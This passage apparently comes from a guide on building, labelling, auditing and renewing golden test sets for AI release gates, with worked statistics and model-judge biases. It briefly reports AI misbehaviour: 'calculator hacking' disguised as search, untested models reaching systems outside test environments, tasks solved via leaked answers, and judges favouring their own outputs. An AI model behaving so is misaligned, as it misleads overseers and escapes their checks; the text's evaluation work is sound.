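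The system under test needs the same care. The checklist warns against testing through a developer interface (an API) when the risk arises in a consumer chatbot. Anthropic has run evaluations of suicide-related conversations without Claude's system prompt to get a clearer view of the underlying model. That makes sense for research, but the gate has to test the whole release candidate. The difference in safety between an API and a chatbot may be small, however. Transluce, one of the groups now assessing OpenAI's work, had special access to compare the two in an August 2026 mental health evaluation. It found that, apart from banners listing crisis resources, the consumer chatbots were generally no safer than the same developers' APIs.

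### Listing the situations

Anthropic's guide distinguishes requests for something harmful, such as instructions for self-harm, from requests made with harmless intentions but a high risk of accidental harm, such as asking for the right dose of a drug. The company needs items of both kinds. The wellbeing checklist adds several levels of severity, and differences in tone, language and region, since slang and crisis services vary from place to place. Combining these features gives a grid, where an empty cell shows a situation that the set would miss.

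Each harmful item also needs a harmless look-alike, a similarly worded request on the same topic that the model should help with. The first pair below follows an example in the guide, and the other two are invented.

| Harmful item | Harmless look-alike |
|---|---|
| How to carry out a cyberattack on a company | How a company can protect itself against a cyberattack |
| How much of a medicine would be fatal, from a user who has said they want to die | The highest safe daily dose of the same medicine, from a user with a headache |
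| A dating profile meant to get money out of widowed people | A dating profile for a widowed aunt |

Suppose the set has 500 such pairs. A model that refuses everything handles all 500 harmful items correctly and fails all 500 look-alikes, while a model that helps with everything does the reverse. Each model gets half of the items right, but neither gets both items in any pair right, because that requires telling the two requests apart. The company should report the rates for harmful and harmless items separately, as in B's second and third gates, because an average would hide both faults.

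A developer can improve one rate without worsening the other. When Anthropic tested requests across this range for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, it reported 45% fewer unnecessary refusals while keeping strong safeguards against harmful requests. Experts need to review the look-alikes too, because a question about defending a network can sometimes lead the model to give instructions for attacking one.

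CIP's *When Safety Evals Select Against the Best Responses* goes further and argues for "green lines", tests of whether a model moved towards the best version of an interaction. These would catch a harmless but useless reply to a distressed user. They are harder to use as blocking tests because people agree more easily on what is dangerous than on what is best. B's company could track the results until its annotators agree well enough to set a limit.

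### Whole conversations

Some harmful requests can be recognised only over several messages. In one of the guide's examples, a user asks a series of questions that disguise a romance scam as an attempt to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. A kind relative could have asked any one of the questions, but together they reveal a plan to target vulnerable people, so an annotator who saw only one could not label it correctly. People also extract harmful information by escalating slowly, and Anthropic warns that a model may handle the first message well and respond badly by the fifth.

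Anthropic fails the model if it gives an inappropriate response at any point in the conversation, so longer conversations are harder to pass. A model with an independent 1% chance of a bad answer at each of ten turns would fail 9.6% of conversations. The company therefore cannot apply its 2% limit for single requests to conversations without adjusting it.

A developer testing multi-turn conversations also has to choose between fixed scripts and simulated users. A scripted fourth message may make no sense after the model's third answer. Anthropic describes having another model play the user and respond to what the tested model writes. This makes the conversations more realistic, but A and B no longer receive the same messages, so the paired comparison is somewhat less precise. Simulated users may also behave differently from real ones, and the checklist includes checking them against real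 use where possible.

In its evaluation, Transluce ran more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users and 77 model versions, using anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about real conversations to make the users more realistic. If the conversations were evenly spread, each model version met each user about four times. The uncertainty about a single version therefore depends largely on the number of users, just as it depends largely on the number of documents when a test asks several questions about each one.

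As a rough guide, Anthropic's checklist suggests at least 100 distinct items for complex conversations and 1,000 for simpler single-turn tests. A hundred conversations may be enough to find common problems, but they are far too few for B's fourth gate, because even if none of them fails, the true failure rate could still be about 3%.

### Collecting the items

Real conversations are the best source of everyday items, provided the company has the right to use them and removes personal details. A random sample reflects ordinary use but contains little on uncommon topics. If 3% of conversations are about medicine, a random sample of 1,000 will include about 30 of them. The company may prefer to include 200 to score medicine separately, but it must then weight medicine at its true 3% share when it calculates the overall score. If B passes 70% of the 200 medical items and 86% of the other 800,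 its overall score is 85.5% with this weighting and 82.8% without it.

A golden set should draw on past incidents, because the company already knows those failures are possible. It should also include variations on each incident, or developers may fix only the wording that caused the trouble. Experts can suggest situations that staff would not think of and describe a good response. Anthropic suggests psychologists, biologists or political scientists, depending on the risk. Over 30 clinical experts helped Transluce define and validate its 14 behaviours. Seven of the behaviours were exploratory ones that Transluce identified during the evaluation, so a coverage plan has to leave room for additions.

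Language models can generate variants of all these items. In 2023 Anthropic could use them to produce multiple-choice tests in minutes instead of days or months, but people had to check the tests because the models could introduce biases and made-up facts. Variants of one situation also count as related items when error bars are calculated. Newly written material is less likely to have appeared in a model's training data.

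Small formatting choices need to be settled at this point. Anthropic found that changing the answer options of MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, from (A) to (1) could change accuracy by about 5%. If A and B were tested with different formats, the format difference alone could shift the results by more than B's 2-point margin.

### Labelling

Open conversation rarely has one right answer, so the reference for an item consists of criteria for passing and human verdicts on sample responses. The labelling guide defines each criterion and gives a clear pass, a clear failure and several borderline cases with reasons. It also specifies how severe each kind of failure is. The annotators should see the whole conversation and record their verdict beside it. Husain complained that the plugin asked whether he would have scored any case differently but showed him only totals for each label, so he could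 not tell without reading the cases.

Annotators should reach their verdicts before they see anyone else's. In OpenAI's July 2026 audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, engineers formed a judgement from the problem, the tests and the reference solution before they looked at an automated analysis. They had trained on the categories and edge cases beforehand.

Suppose two annotators label 200 responses from the assistant as violations or acceptable.

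| | Second: violation | Second: acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First: violation** | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| **First: acceptable** | 10 | 160 | 170 |
| **Total** | 30 | 170 | 200 |

They agree on 180 responses, or 90%. Much of this agreement could be luck, because most responses are acceptable. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for it. Each annotator calls 15% of the responses violations. If they did so at random, they would agree on a proportion of

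0.15 × 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.745.

Kappa divides the agreement they achieved beyond chance by the most they could have achieved:

κ = (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.61.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. An annotator who marked every response acceptable would agree with the first annotator 85% of the time but have a kappa of 0.

By common rules of thumb, a kappa of around 0.61 is moderate to substantial agreement, but it may not be good enough for this gate. The annotators agreed on only half of the 40 responses that at least one of them called violations. The disputed responses make up 10% of the sample, while the gate has to distinguish a violation rate of 1.5% from one of 2%. With 200 responses, the kappa also has a wide 95% interval, roughly 0.45 to 0.76.

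Kappa depends on how common violations are. If the annotators still agreed on 90% of responses but half of all the responses were violations, kappa would be 0.80. The company should therefore keep the full table rather than rely on a fixed kappa threshold. It should also calculate kappa before the annotators discuss their verdicts, since afterwards it would mostly reflect persuasion rather than independent agreement.

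An adjudicator, usually someone with more expertise, then reads the 20 disputed responses and both annotators' reasons. If one annotator missed a sentence, the adjudicator corrects the label. If the guide was unclear, the adjudicator changes it, and the annotators recheck earlier responses that the new wording applies to. The company will later use these labels to help check its model judge, so mistakes left in them would spread to the automated grading.

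### When competent people still disagree

Some disagreements remain after a careful reading. Transluce found that recent models still helped with creative writing about suicide even when details suggested that the story was about the user. One clinician might consider this harmful, while another might think that a refusal would drive the user away.

Dropping the item is reasonable if it is badly written, for instance if nobody can tell what the user wants. But dropping every disputed item makes the set easier than real use. Suppose B passes 95% of clear cases and 60% of disputed ones, and a tenth of all cases are disputed. Its true pass rate is 91.5%, but the cleaned set would show 95%.

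If the annotators disagree about what the company wants, the company has to clarify its policy, because a vote among more annotators cannot settle the question. It might decide that B may write fiction about suicide but must respond to the user directly when the story closely matches what they have said about themselves. The company also risks choosing a rule because it is easy to apply. "Every response must contain a helpline number" would produce almost perfect agreement between annotators, but it would pass a cold reply with a number at the end. High agreement shows that people apply a rule consistently, but it is only weak evidence that the rule has construct validity.

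Where both views are reasonable and the policy can't decide between them, the company can keep the spread of labels. If six of ten experts call a response a violation, it might count as 0.6 of a violation in a tracked score. Two annotators are too few for this. If 80% of competent people would call a response a violation, two annotators will disagree 32% of the time and agree on the minority view 4% of the time. Collecting ten labels for every item would be expensive, so it makes sense to do it only where the first two annotators and the adjudicator couldn't settle the label.

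A blocking test needs a definite outcome, so most of its items should have settled labels. For the disputed items, the company could set a separate limit on how much worse B may do than A. It would then notice if B's answers shifted sharply in one direction, even though nobody can say exactly what those answers should be.

### Trying the set on known models

Before using the set to judge B, the company should run it on models whose quality it already knows. A model that refuses everything should fail the look-alikes. One that gives a warning and then complies should fail the harmful items, and one that answers every message with a helpline number should fail the items that require care. If any of them passes, the criteria have a loophole. The company should also read the items that its best models fail, because the reference may be wrong.

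Transluce's results show the kind of separation to look for. GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions and mania in roughly 69% to 82% of simulated conversations, compared with 2% to 36% for the newest models. Transluce notes that models of the GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 generation have been associated with cases of suicide and psychosis, so there was reason beyond the test itself to expect them to do badly. Transluce presented the gap as evidence of progress, not as a check on the test. It also tested the older models only through an API, where they may have behaved differently from the chatbots people had used.

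A model without its usual safeguards is another useful bad example, but running it is risky. Anthropic sometimes disables safeguards to measure baseline behaviour, and warns that such a model may reach systems outside the test environment. After incidents of its own, it hardened its test environments and temporarily stopped many evaluations that gave models internet access. It uses real-time monitoring for the web-search tests that still need a connection.

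Anthropic also wants developers to document how they configured a test so that others can reproduce it. For B's set, that record would include the labelling guide, the kappa table and the results on known models. Anthropic's priorities for developers are to define what they want to measure before testing, check AI graders against human judgement and report uncertainty. This advice comes from one developer's experience, but other developers' audits give separate reasons to take it seriously.

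### What audits of respected sets found

SWE-bench Verified measures how well models fix real problems in open-source software, using automated tests to check the fixes. To create it in 2024, OpenAI had three experts independently review each of 1,699 problems from an older benchmark, then kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems.

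In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests demanded one particular implementation. One problem's tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned, so a valid solution with a different name would fail. In another 18.8% of the problems, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for. The 2024 reviewers had been looking for such faults. These faults may be easier to notice once strong models have produced many solutions, because a correct solution that fails gives the reviewer something specific to investigate.

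OpenAI chose the 138 problems because a model struggled with them, so the 59.4% rate does not apply to the whole set. If the other 362 were sound, the overall rate would be about 16%. Choosing problems this way was also more likely to turn up tests that reject good solutions than tests that accept bad ones.

After the February audit, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. In July it audited its 731 public tasks, and an automated filter flagged 286 of them. AI agents examined each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final judgement. Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task. The agent-assisted review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the set) and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

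This audit also looked for tests that let incomplete solutions pass. In 9.4% of tasks, this was the fault engineers identified most often, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. A developer that relied on agents alone would have missed many of these faults. The engineers saw only the flagged tasks, so they would have missed any faults in the other 445. The top reported pass rate was 80.3%, which means about 144 failures. Since at least 200 tasks were broken, the model with that score must have passed at least 56 or so of them.

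Expert authorship did not prevent errors in mathematics either. FrontierMath consists of original, mostly unpublished problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. In May 2026 Epoch AI, the research institute behind it, announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a full human review would follow. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that, as of June, Epoch had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

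According to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article on an agency's blog, the corrections raised scores across the board but left rankings mostly unchanged. If so, the faulty version ranked models fairly well but understated how good they were. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced that the new version showed a significant increase in AI's mathematical abilities, but some of any rise between the two versions must come from the corrected answers.

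All three sets contain difficult problems that take experts a long time to check, so a company's questions about everyday letters and recipes may have fewer errors. But a verdict on a conversation about suicide depends on judgement in a way that a mathematical answer doesn't, and most companies will not pay five or six experts to review each item.

### Why errors matter most near the ceiling

Suppose a share *e* of the items have faulty references, so that the grader marks even a correct answer as a failure. A model with a true failure rate of *f* will then have an apparent failure rate of

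*f* + *e*(1 − *f*).

Suppose *e* is 5%. If a model fails half of the items, its apparent failure rate is 52.5%, and fewer than one in 20 of the apparent failures are false. If it fails 2% of the items, its apparent failure rate is 6.9%, and about 71% of the apparent failures are false. A developer that trained its next model to avoid these apparent failures would mostly be teaching it to give wrong answers.

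Progress also becomes harder to see. If A truly fails 4% of items and B fails 2%, B has halved the number of failures, but the test shows 8.8% and 6.9%, a reduction of about a fifth. SWE-bench Verified had reached roughly this point when the best score was 80.9%. If the 82 faulty problems had been impossible to pass, a perfect programmer would have scored only 83.6%. Models could still raise their scores by knowing what the hidden tests required, and OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible.

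An absolute limit is especially sensitive to faulty criteria. B may commit at most 12 violations on the 1,000 adversarial items. If it truly commits five, but faulty criteria on another ten items cause acceptable answers to be marked as violations, it will appear to commit about 15, and the gate will block a good model. A model with 150 true violations would be blocked with or without the extra ten.

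When two models are compared, faulty items that both fail cancel out, but those that only one fails distort the result. A and B disagreed on 110 of the 1,000 everyday items, with 60 passed only by A and 50 only by B. Suppose a blind review of all 110 finds errors only among the 60, in 15 items where B's answer was also correct but the reference was too narrow to accept it. Correcting these items, 1.5% of the set, leaves A with 45 wins and B with 50, so the difference changes from −1 point to +0.5. The lower confidence bound rises from −2.7 to about −1.1, so B now passes its 2-point margin and the release decision changes.

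## Keeping a golden set secret and renewing it

Even a golden set with correct answers loses value over time. A model may have seen the items in training, or its developers may have tuned it to do well on them without training on them. Models may improve until nearly all of them pass. The company may change its policy, or users may change their habits, until the items no longer match the assistant's job. Each problem needs its own remedy. For example, keeping an item secret doesn't help if the current policy has made its answer wrong.

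### Items that reach the training data

A test set is contaminated when its items have entered a model's training data. The model may then do well because it recognises the items. Business Standard reports that Anthropic recommends new and varied test data to reduce this risk.

Developers can lose track of what they trained on. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 at first stated that the company had trained only on the public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract reasoning. Anthropic later corrected this because the training data had also included the public test puzzles. Only the semi-private set, which it had not trained on, could still give a clean score, so it replaced its chart of public test scores with results from that set.

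A model with internet access can also find answers during the test. Anthropic lowered one of Claude Opus 4.6's scores on BrowseComp, a web-research test, from 86.81% to 86.57% after a better check flagged 11 problems that the model had solved in unintended ways. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems, the model still solved eight of them.

In the example, the company's golden set is most likely to leak through the company's own data. The everyday items came from real conversations, and the company may also train new models on real conversations. It therefore has to exclude the golden set from training, along with copies in bug reports and annotators' files. Searching the training data for the text of each item will find exact copies but may miss translations and paraphrases. The company should retire any item that has leaked.

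### Tuning to the items without training on them

Suppose B's developers try 30 system prompts, run each on the golden set, keep the best and then adjust it wherever the score is low. They never train on an item, but their choices come to depend on the quirks of these 1,000 items. This is adaptive overfitting, and the usual error bars don't account for it because they are calculated as if nobody had used the test results to build the model.

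*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how much repeated submissions can inflate a score. Someone facing 1,000 yes-or-no questions with hidden answers could submit 500 sheets of random answers, keep the half or so that score above 50%, and answer each question by a majority vote of those sheets. Each kept sheet is right slightly more often than chance on these questions, and the vote adds up these small advantages. The combined sheet will score about 65%, but would get only about 50% on new questions. In the worst case, the gap between the score and the true accuracy grows with √(*k*/*n*), where *k* is the number of submissions and *n* the number of questions.

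The Ladder is a method for limiting overfitting to the test set in machine-learning competitions. It stores a team's best score and releases a new score only if that beats the stored one by a set margin. Otherwise the team sees its old score again. With a margin of 2 points, a team can see at most about 50 improvements, however many versions it submits, so it learns very little from small fluctuations. The error of the best score grows at most with the cube root of log(*k*)/*n*, where *k* is the number of submissions and *n* is the number of test examples. When every score is released, the error can grow with √*k*. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies √*k* by ten but raises the Ladder's bound by only about a quarter.

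A practical version sets the margin at one standard error of the paired difference between the new submission and the best one so far. On the company's 1,000 items, that would be about 1 point. Blum and Hardt attacked this version with random answers to 4,000 hidden labels. Its scores were only slightly too good, while an ordinary leaderboard's scores quickly became misleading.

The Ladder has two drawbacks for a release gate. It reports only improvements, but a gate has to detect when a candidate is worse. It also assumes that each team has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so a sealed set queried by five teams would need about five times as many items as one queried by a single team.

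*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes a reusable holdout, a sealed set that developers can query only through a program called Thresholdout. The program compares a version's score on the open data with its score on the sealed data. If the two are close, the developers learn only that they are close. If they differ, which is a sign of overfitting, the developers receive the sealed score with random noise added. For example, if a version scored 88% on the open items and 87% on the sealed ones, the developers would learn almost nothing about the sealed items.

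The Ladder limits how often developers see a new best score, and Thresholdout limits how often they see any sealed score. The number of queries Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the size of the sealed set, provided the number of overfitted versions grows no faster than the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) treats this limit on overfitted versions as a weakness. The Ladder and Thresholdout both assume that the items are a random sample of the cases the developer cares about, so neither helps when users change.

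A company that tests a few candidates per release can use a simpler method and report only whether each one passed. Suppose three unacceptable candidates fail and the developers learn nothing else. They would have built the same fourth candidate whichever items the first three failed, so it isn't tuned to the set. The company then only has to divide its 5% error rate among the four, as it would for any group of candidates. This argument no longer works once developers see which items a candidate failed.

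Honest reuse of a test set often does less damage than the theory allows. Blum and Hardt found little overfitting in a contest on Kaggle, a competition website, where 200 teams made 1,785 valid submissions against 3,600 test items. Their explanation is that people who check only whether a new version clearly beats their best one are already, in effect, following the Ladder.

### Picking the best of many private tests

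Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that ranks models by visitors' votes. Each visitor enters a prompt and chooses between two anonymous answers. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed data from about 2 million of these contests and found that some developers were testing several versions privately and were free to publish only the best. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before it released its Llama 4 models, or 43 including those on the site's leaderboard for images.

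Every score contains some luck, so the highest of several scores is too high on average. To show this, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlap. They do, but a developer who publishes only the higher score is taking advantage of this kind of noise. The intervals imply a standard error of about 11 points per score, so the best of 27 identical copies would score a little over 20 points too high on average.

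The size of the effect on the real leaderboard is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated it. One passage of their paper gives a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 versions, and another gives about 100 points from testing ten. LMArena replied that these figures depend on a spread between versions that the researchers chose arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling towards zero as new votes arrive. It added that any developer may test privately, under a policy it had published in March 2024. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes.

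Both sides have a stake, since LMArena runs the leaderboard and several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on it. LMArena is probably right that fresh votes remove the luck, and by labelling scores provisional it concedes that luck affects them at first. But fresh votes from the same visitors can't show whether a developer has picked the version that suits those visitors rather than the one that is best in general.

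Training on material similar to a test can also inflate a model's score. Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena conversations in a model's training data from zero to 70%, and its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The change did little for its performance on other tasks. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a model judge, so the result is weak evidence about the live leaderboard. It is more relevant to a golden set, which is also fixed. If B's developers train it on thousands of imitations of the golden items, its score may rise much more than its usefulness.

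As with saved training versions, the company should choose the winner on separate data and test only that winner on the sealed set. If it has already used the sealed set to choose, it should score the winner again on items it didn't use for the choice.

### Items that become too easy or out of date

A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better. Saturation can also hide a regression. If every model passes 900 of 1,000 items, a fall from 80% to 65% on the remaining 100 lowers the overall score by only 1.5 points, which is within B's 2-point margin.

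The remedy is to add harder items and report them separately. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, includes new, harder tests of the model's safeguards. The harder items should still come from situations that users meet, or the company will measure B's skill at puzzles. Some easy items are worth keeping, because failing an item that every earlier model passed is a clear warning.

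A policy change can make a reference wrong. If the company decides that B may now give standard medicine doses, an item whose reference labels such an answer a violation will penalise the right behaviour. If the team records which policy rule each item tests, it can find and relabel the affected items on the day the rule changes.

Changes in use are more gradual, and only new samples of real conversations will reveal them. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study of ChatGPT by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, found that the rate of a given kind of misbehaviour typically varied more while one model was in use than between one model and the next. Some of that variation may come from changes to the system prompt, but it suggests that a sample of conversations can become unrepresentative within months.

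### A rotation scheme

The company could divide its items as follows. The numbers are invented.

| Part | Items | Who may run it | Renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development set | 2,000 | Anyone working on the model | Receives items retired from the sealed set |
| Sealed gate set, rotating part | 800 | A small team outside model development | 200 items replaced each quarter |
| Sealed gate set, anchor items | 200 | The same team | Fixed, except for leaks and errors |

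Developers can see every answer on the development set and use the set as often as they like. For the sealed set, the testing team logs each run, including the candidate, the date, who requested it and what the developers were told. When the developers ask why B failed, the team might tell them that the trouble was in medical questions and let them look for examples in the development set. It should log this too, because each hint makes the sealed set a little less independent of the next candidate. Sending sealed prompts to another company's model also exposes them.

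Anchor items stay the same from quarter to quarter, so they help show whether a change in scores comes from the models or from the new items. They should be a random sample of the set, because easy items would saturate first. They are also the most likely to leak because they have been in use longest, so the company should not rely on them alone.

The company should write down in advance when an item leaves the sealed set:

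- It has leaked, or someone has found it in the training data.
- The policy has changed and no clear answer remains.
- A blind review has found it faulty.
- It has been in the rotating part for four quarters.

The company does not remove an item because B failed it, since removing only the items B fails would distort the comparison. It makes any replacements before it tests a candidate, then runs both A and B on the new set. A repaired B has to pass on new items, and 200 are too few for a 2-point margin, so the company also needs a reserve of unused items.

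### Fresh items from real conversations

Replacing 200 items a quarter takes a steady supply of realistic prompts. Deployment simulation, a method described in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), could provide them. OpenAI takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last answer and has the candidate write a new one. It then searches the new answers for unfamiliar failures and estimates how often known ones occur. After the release, it compares these estimates with the actual rates.

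Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They removed identifying information and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business accounts and conversations with attached files, so the results may not apply to them.

When the rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. Its estimates of the rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 it might give 15 or 6.7.

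But some errors were much larger. In "calculator hacking", a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would do this 1.7 times in 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. For GPT-5.4, the method also did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. The method's predictions were closer in 11 of 20 categories, and in 8 of the 11 whose rates changed substantially.

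To find the cause, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 through the simulation of its own deployment and compared the result with its real behaviour. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated and real systems, and a smaller part came from changes in what users asked. A company that borrows the method should therefore have model A regenerate its old answers in the same simulated system as model B, so that errors affecting both models alike partly cancel.

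Conversations that involve tools are harder to replay, because the assistant may edit files or send requests, and an untested model should not do that on live systems. OpenAI has another language model simulate the tools' responses, with access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, records of past tool calls and read-only connections to outside services. In a test on coding sessions by OpenAI's employees, a third model tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulating model lacked these resources and 49.5% of the time when it had them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. In a later post, OpenAI warned that inconsistencies in the simulated responses can still reveal to the model that it is being tested.

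OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure failures that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. The method also simulates only one answer, so it would miss a conversation that goes wrong three messages later, and it can't predict how people will use a new feature.

A developer without conversation records can start from public ones. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. The simulation identified the better of two models 64% of the time, which is informative but not enough to decide a release.

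In these cases, the simulation provides realistic prompts and the candidate's answers but no trusted verdicts. Before a conversation can go into the sealed set, people still have to write criteria for it and label sample answers, and the company has to keep it out of the training data.

### Comparing scores across versions

Suppose A scored 86% on the old sealed set. The company runs both models on the new set, where A scores 82% and B scores 83%. The new items are harder, and B is 1 point better than A. Comparing B's new score with A's old one would have made B look 3 points worse. If the models disagree as often as before, then with 1,000 items the lower bound on B's lead is about −0.7 points, so B passes its 2-point margin.

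Adding A's 4-point drop to B's score gives an estimate of 87% for B on the old set. This is a reasonable approximation here, but the method fails for scores near 100%, since a model with 97% on the new set would get 101% on the old one. The 4 points are also uncertain. If the two sets have no items in common, A's change in score has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the true difference in difficulty could plausibly be anything from 1 to 7 points.

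Renewal therefore makes long-term comparison less precise. Replacing only 200 of the 1,000 items gives the change in difficulty a standard error of about 0.7 points, which reaches about 1.5 after a year of such replacements. A company that never replaced an item would avoid this uncertainty, but would gradually lose the ability to tell whether scores rose because models improved or because they had been exposed to the items. The release decision isn't affected, because the company tests both A and B on the current set. For the long-term record, the company can run one old model on every new version of the set, for as long as it can still run that model unchanged.

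In a separate case, B scores 91% on the old items and 84% on fresh ones, while A scores 86% and 85%. B's score falls by 7 points and A's by 1. A's fall is an estimate of how much harder the fresh items are, which leaves 6 points unexplained:

(91 − 84) − (86 − 85) = 6.

The excess suggests that B has been exposed to the old items to some extent, through its training data or its developers' tuning. With 1,000 items of each kind and the same rate of disagreement, the 95% interval for the excess runs from about 3 to 9 points. With 200 fresh items, it would run from about 1 to 11.

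Exposure is one possible explanation. Another is that B is better at the topics the old items cover, and a third is that the company collected the fresh items in a way that favours A. To check for exposure, the company can reword some old items without changing their difficulty and see whether B's advantage disappears. The calculation would miss exposure that A and B share, because both models' scores would then drop by about the same amount on fresh items.

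B leads by 5 points on the old items and would pass easily, but on 1,000 fresh items it trails by 1 point and, as in the first comparison, does not pass. Until the company can explain the difference, it should judge B on the fresh items.

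## How model judges work and the biases they show

Running A and B on 1,000 items produces 2,000 answers, and grading each answer on five criteria requires 10,000 verdicts. A model judge can supply them. It is usually an ordinary language model that receives a judging prompt containing the user's conversation, the answer and grading instructions, and returns a verdict in a form that a program can read.

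Some of a judge's mistakes are random, and these average out over many items. A bias pushes the verdicts in one direction, so adding items doesn't remove it. If bias makes a judge overstate one model's score by 3 points on 1,000 items, it will overstate the score by about as much on 10,000.

### Three formats

In a pairwise choice, the prompt contains two answers to the same request, and the judge picks the better one or declares a tie. A careful developer runs each comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) count an answer as the winner if it wins one run and ties the other, and record a tie if each answer wins once.

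A judge can also score each answer on a scale. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had judges score medical answers from 0 to 5 on accuracy, clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease of verification and completeness. Scores from different judges are hard to compare because some judges are stricter than others. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, yet ranked them above 93.7% of the competing answers.

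With a checklist, the judge gives a yes-or-no verdict on each of several criteria, such as "points to human help" or "gives no information about methods". A program then combines the verdicts. The judge can receive the criteria one at a time or all together. In the prompts that Pombal and colleagues used, a criterion with several parts counts as met only if the response meets every part.

Any of these formats can include a reference answer, such as a correct solution or an expert's reply, so that the judge compares two texts instead of working out the answer itself. But a judge given too narrow a reference will reject good answers, as the tests in SWE-bench Verified did. A reference also doesn't prevent a judge from favouring its own output. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026), 12 models captioned images and graded one another's captions.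 Every model favoured its own captions, whether or not the prompt included captions written by people.

Checklists suit most of B's gates. The harmful-requests gate has a fixed limit, and a pairwise choice could show that B is less harmful than A without showing that B is below the limit. A checklist also gives each model a pass or a fail on each everyday item, which the paired comparison of A and B requires. Pairwise choice is more useful for qualities that are hard to write criteria for, such as tone, which the company tracks but doesn't use as a gate. On the fourth gate, which covers failures that must not occur, a judge can pick out suspicious answers for people to check.

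### Position

Position bias is a judge's tendency to choose an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Researchers measure it by swapping the two answers and counting how many verdicts change. Some verdicts would change even without the swap, because a judge can give different verdicts on the same prompt. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, therefore also sent each original prompt twice and subtracted the changes that repetition produced. If swapping changes 10% of verdicts and repetition changes 4%, the excess is 6 percentage points.

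The clearest improvement in model judges is that the order of the answers now affects their verdicts less. The same tests covered two judges from a 2024 benchmark, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and five models from 2026. Swapping the order of the answers changed 37 in 100 verdicts beyond chance for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, but at most 6 for the newer models, which included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

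Even a 6-point bias toward the first answer can affect a close decision. Suppose models A and B are equally good, A's answer always appears first, and the judge picks the first answer regardless of quality on 6% of pairs. If the judge splits the remaining pairs evenly, A wins 53% of the comparisons instead of 50%. With a 37-point bias, A would win 68.5%.

Weaker judges can have a much larger bias. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested four older families of open-weight models (models that anyone can download) and found that 55.4% of verdicts reversed when the answers swapped places. Random error alone could hardly do this. If a judge picks the answer it prefers with probability *p* each time, independently, the chance that two runs disagree is

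2*p*(1 − *p*),

which is never more than 50%. Gemma 2 reversed 78.8% of its verdicts, about what one would expect from a judge that picked the first answer 88% of the time whatever it contained.

Judging each pair of answers in both orders and counting reversed verdicts as ties removes the advantage of coming first, but it also shrinks real differences. If half of all pairs become ties and those pairs are otherwise typical, a true deficit of 4 points for B will look like 2. B can then pass a non-inferiority test more easily, so the company should report the number of reversals beside the result.

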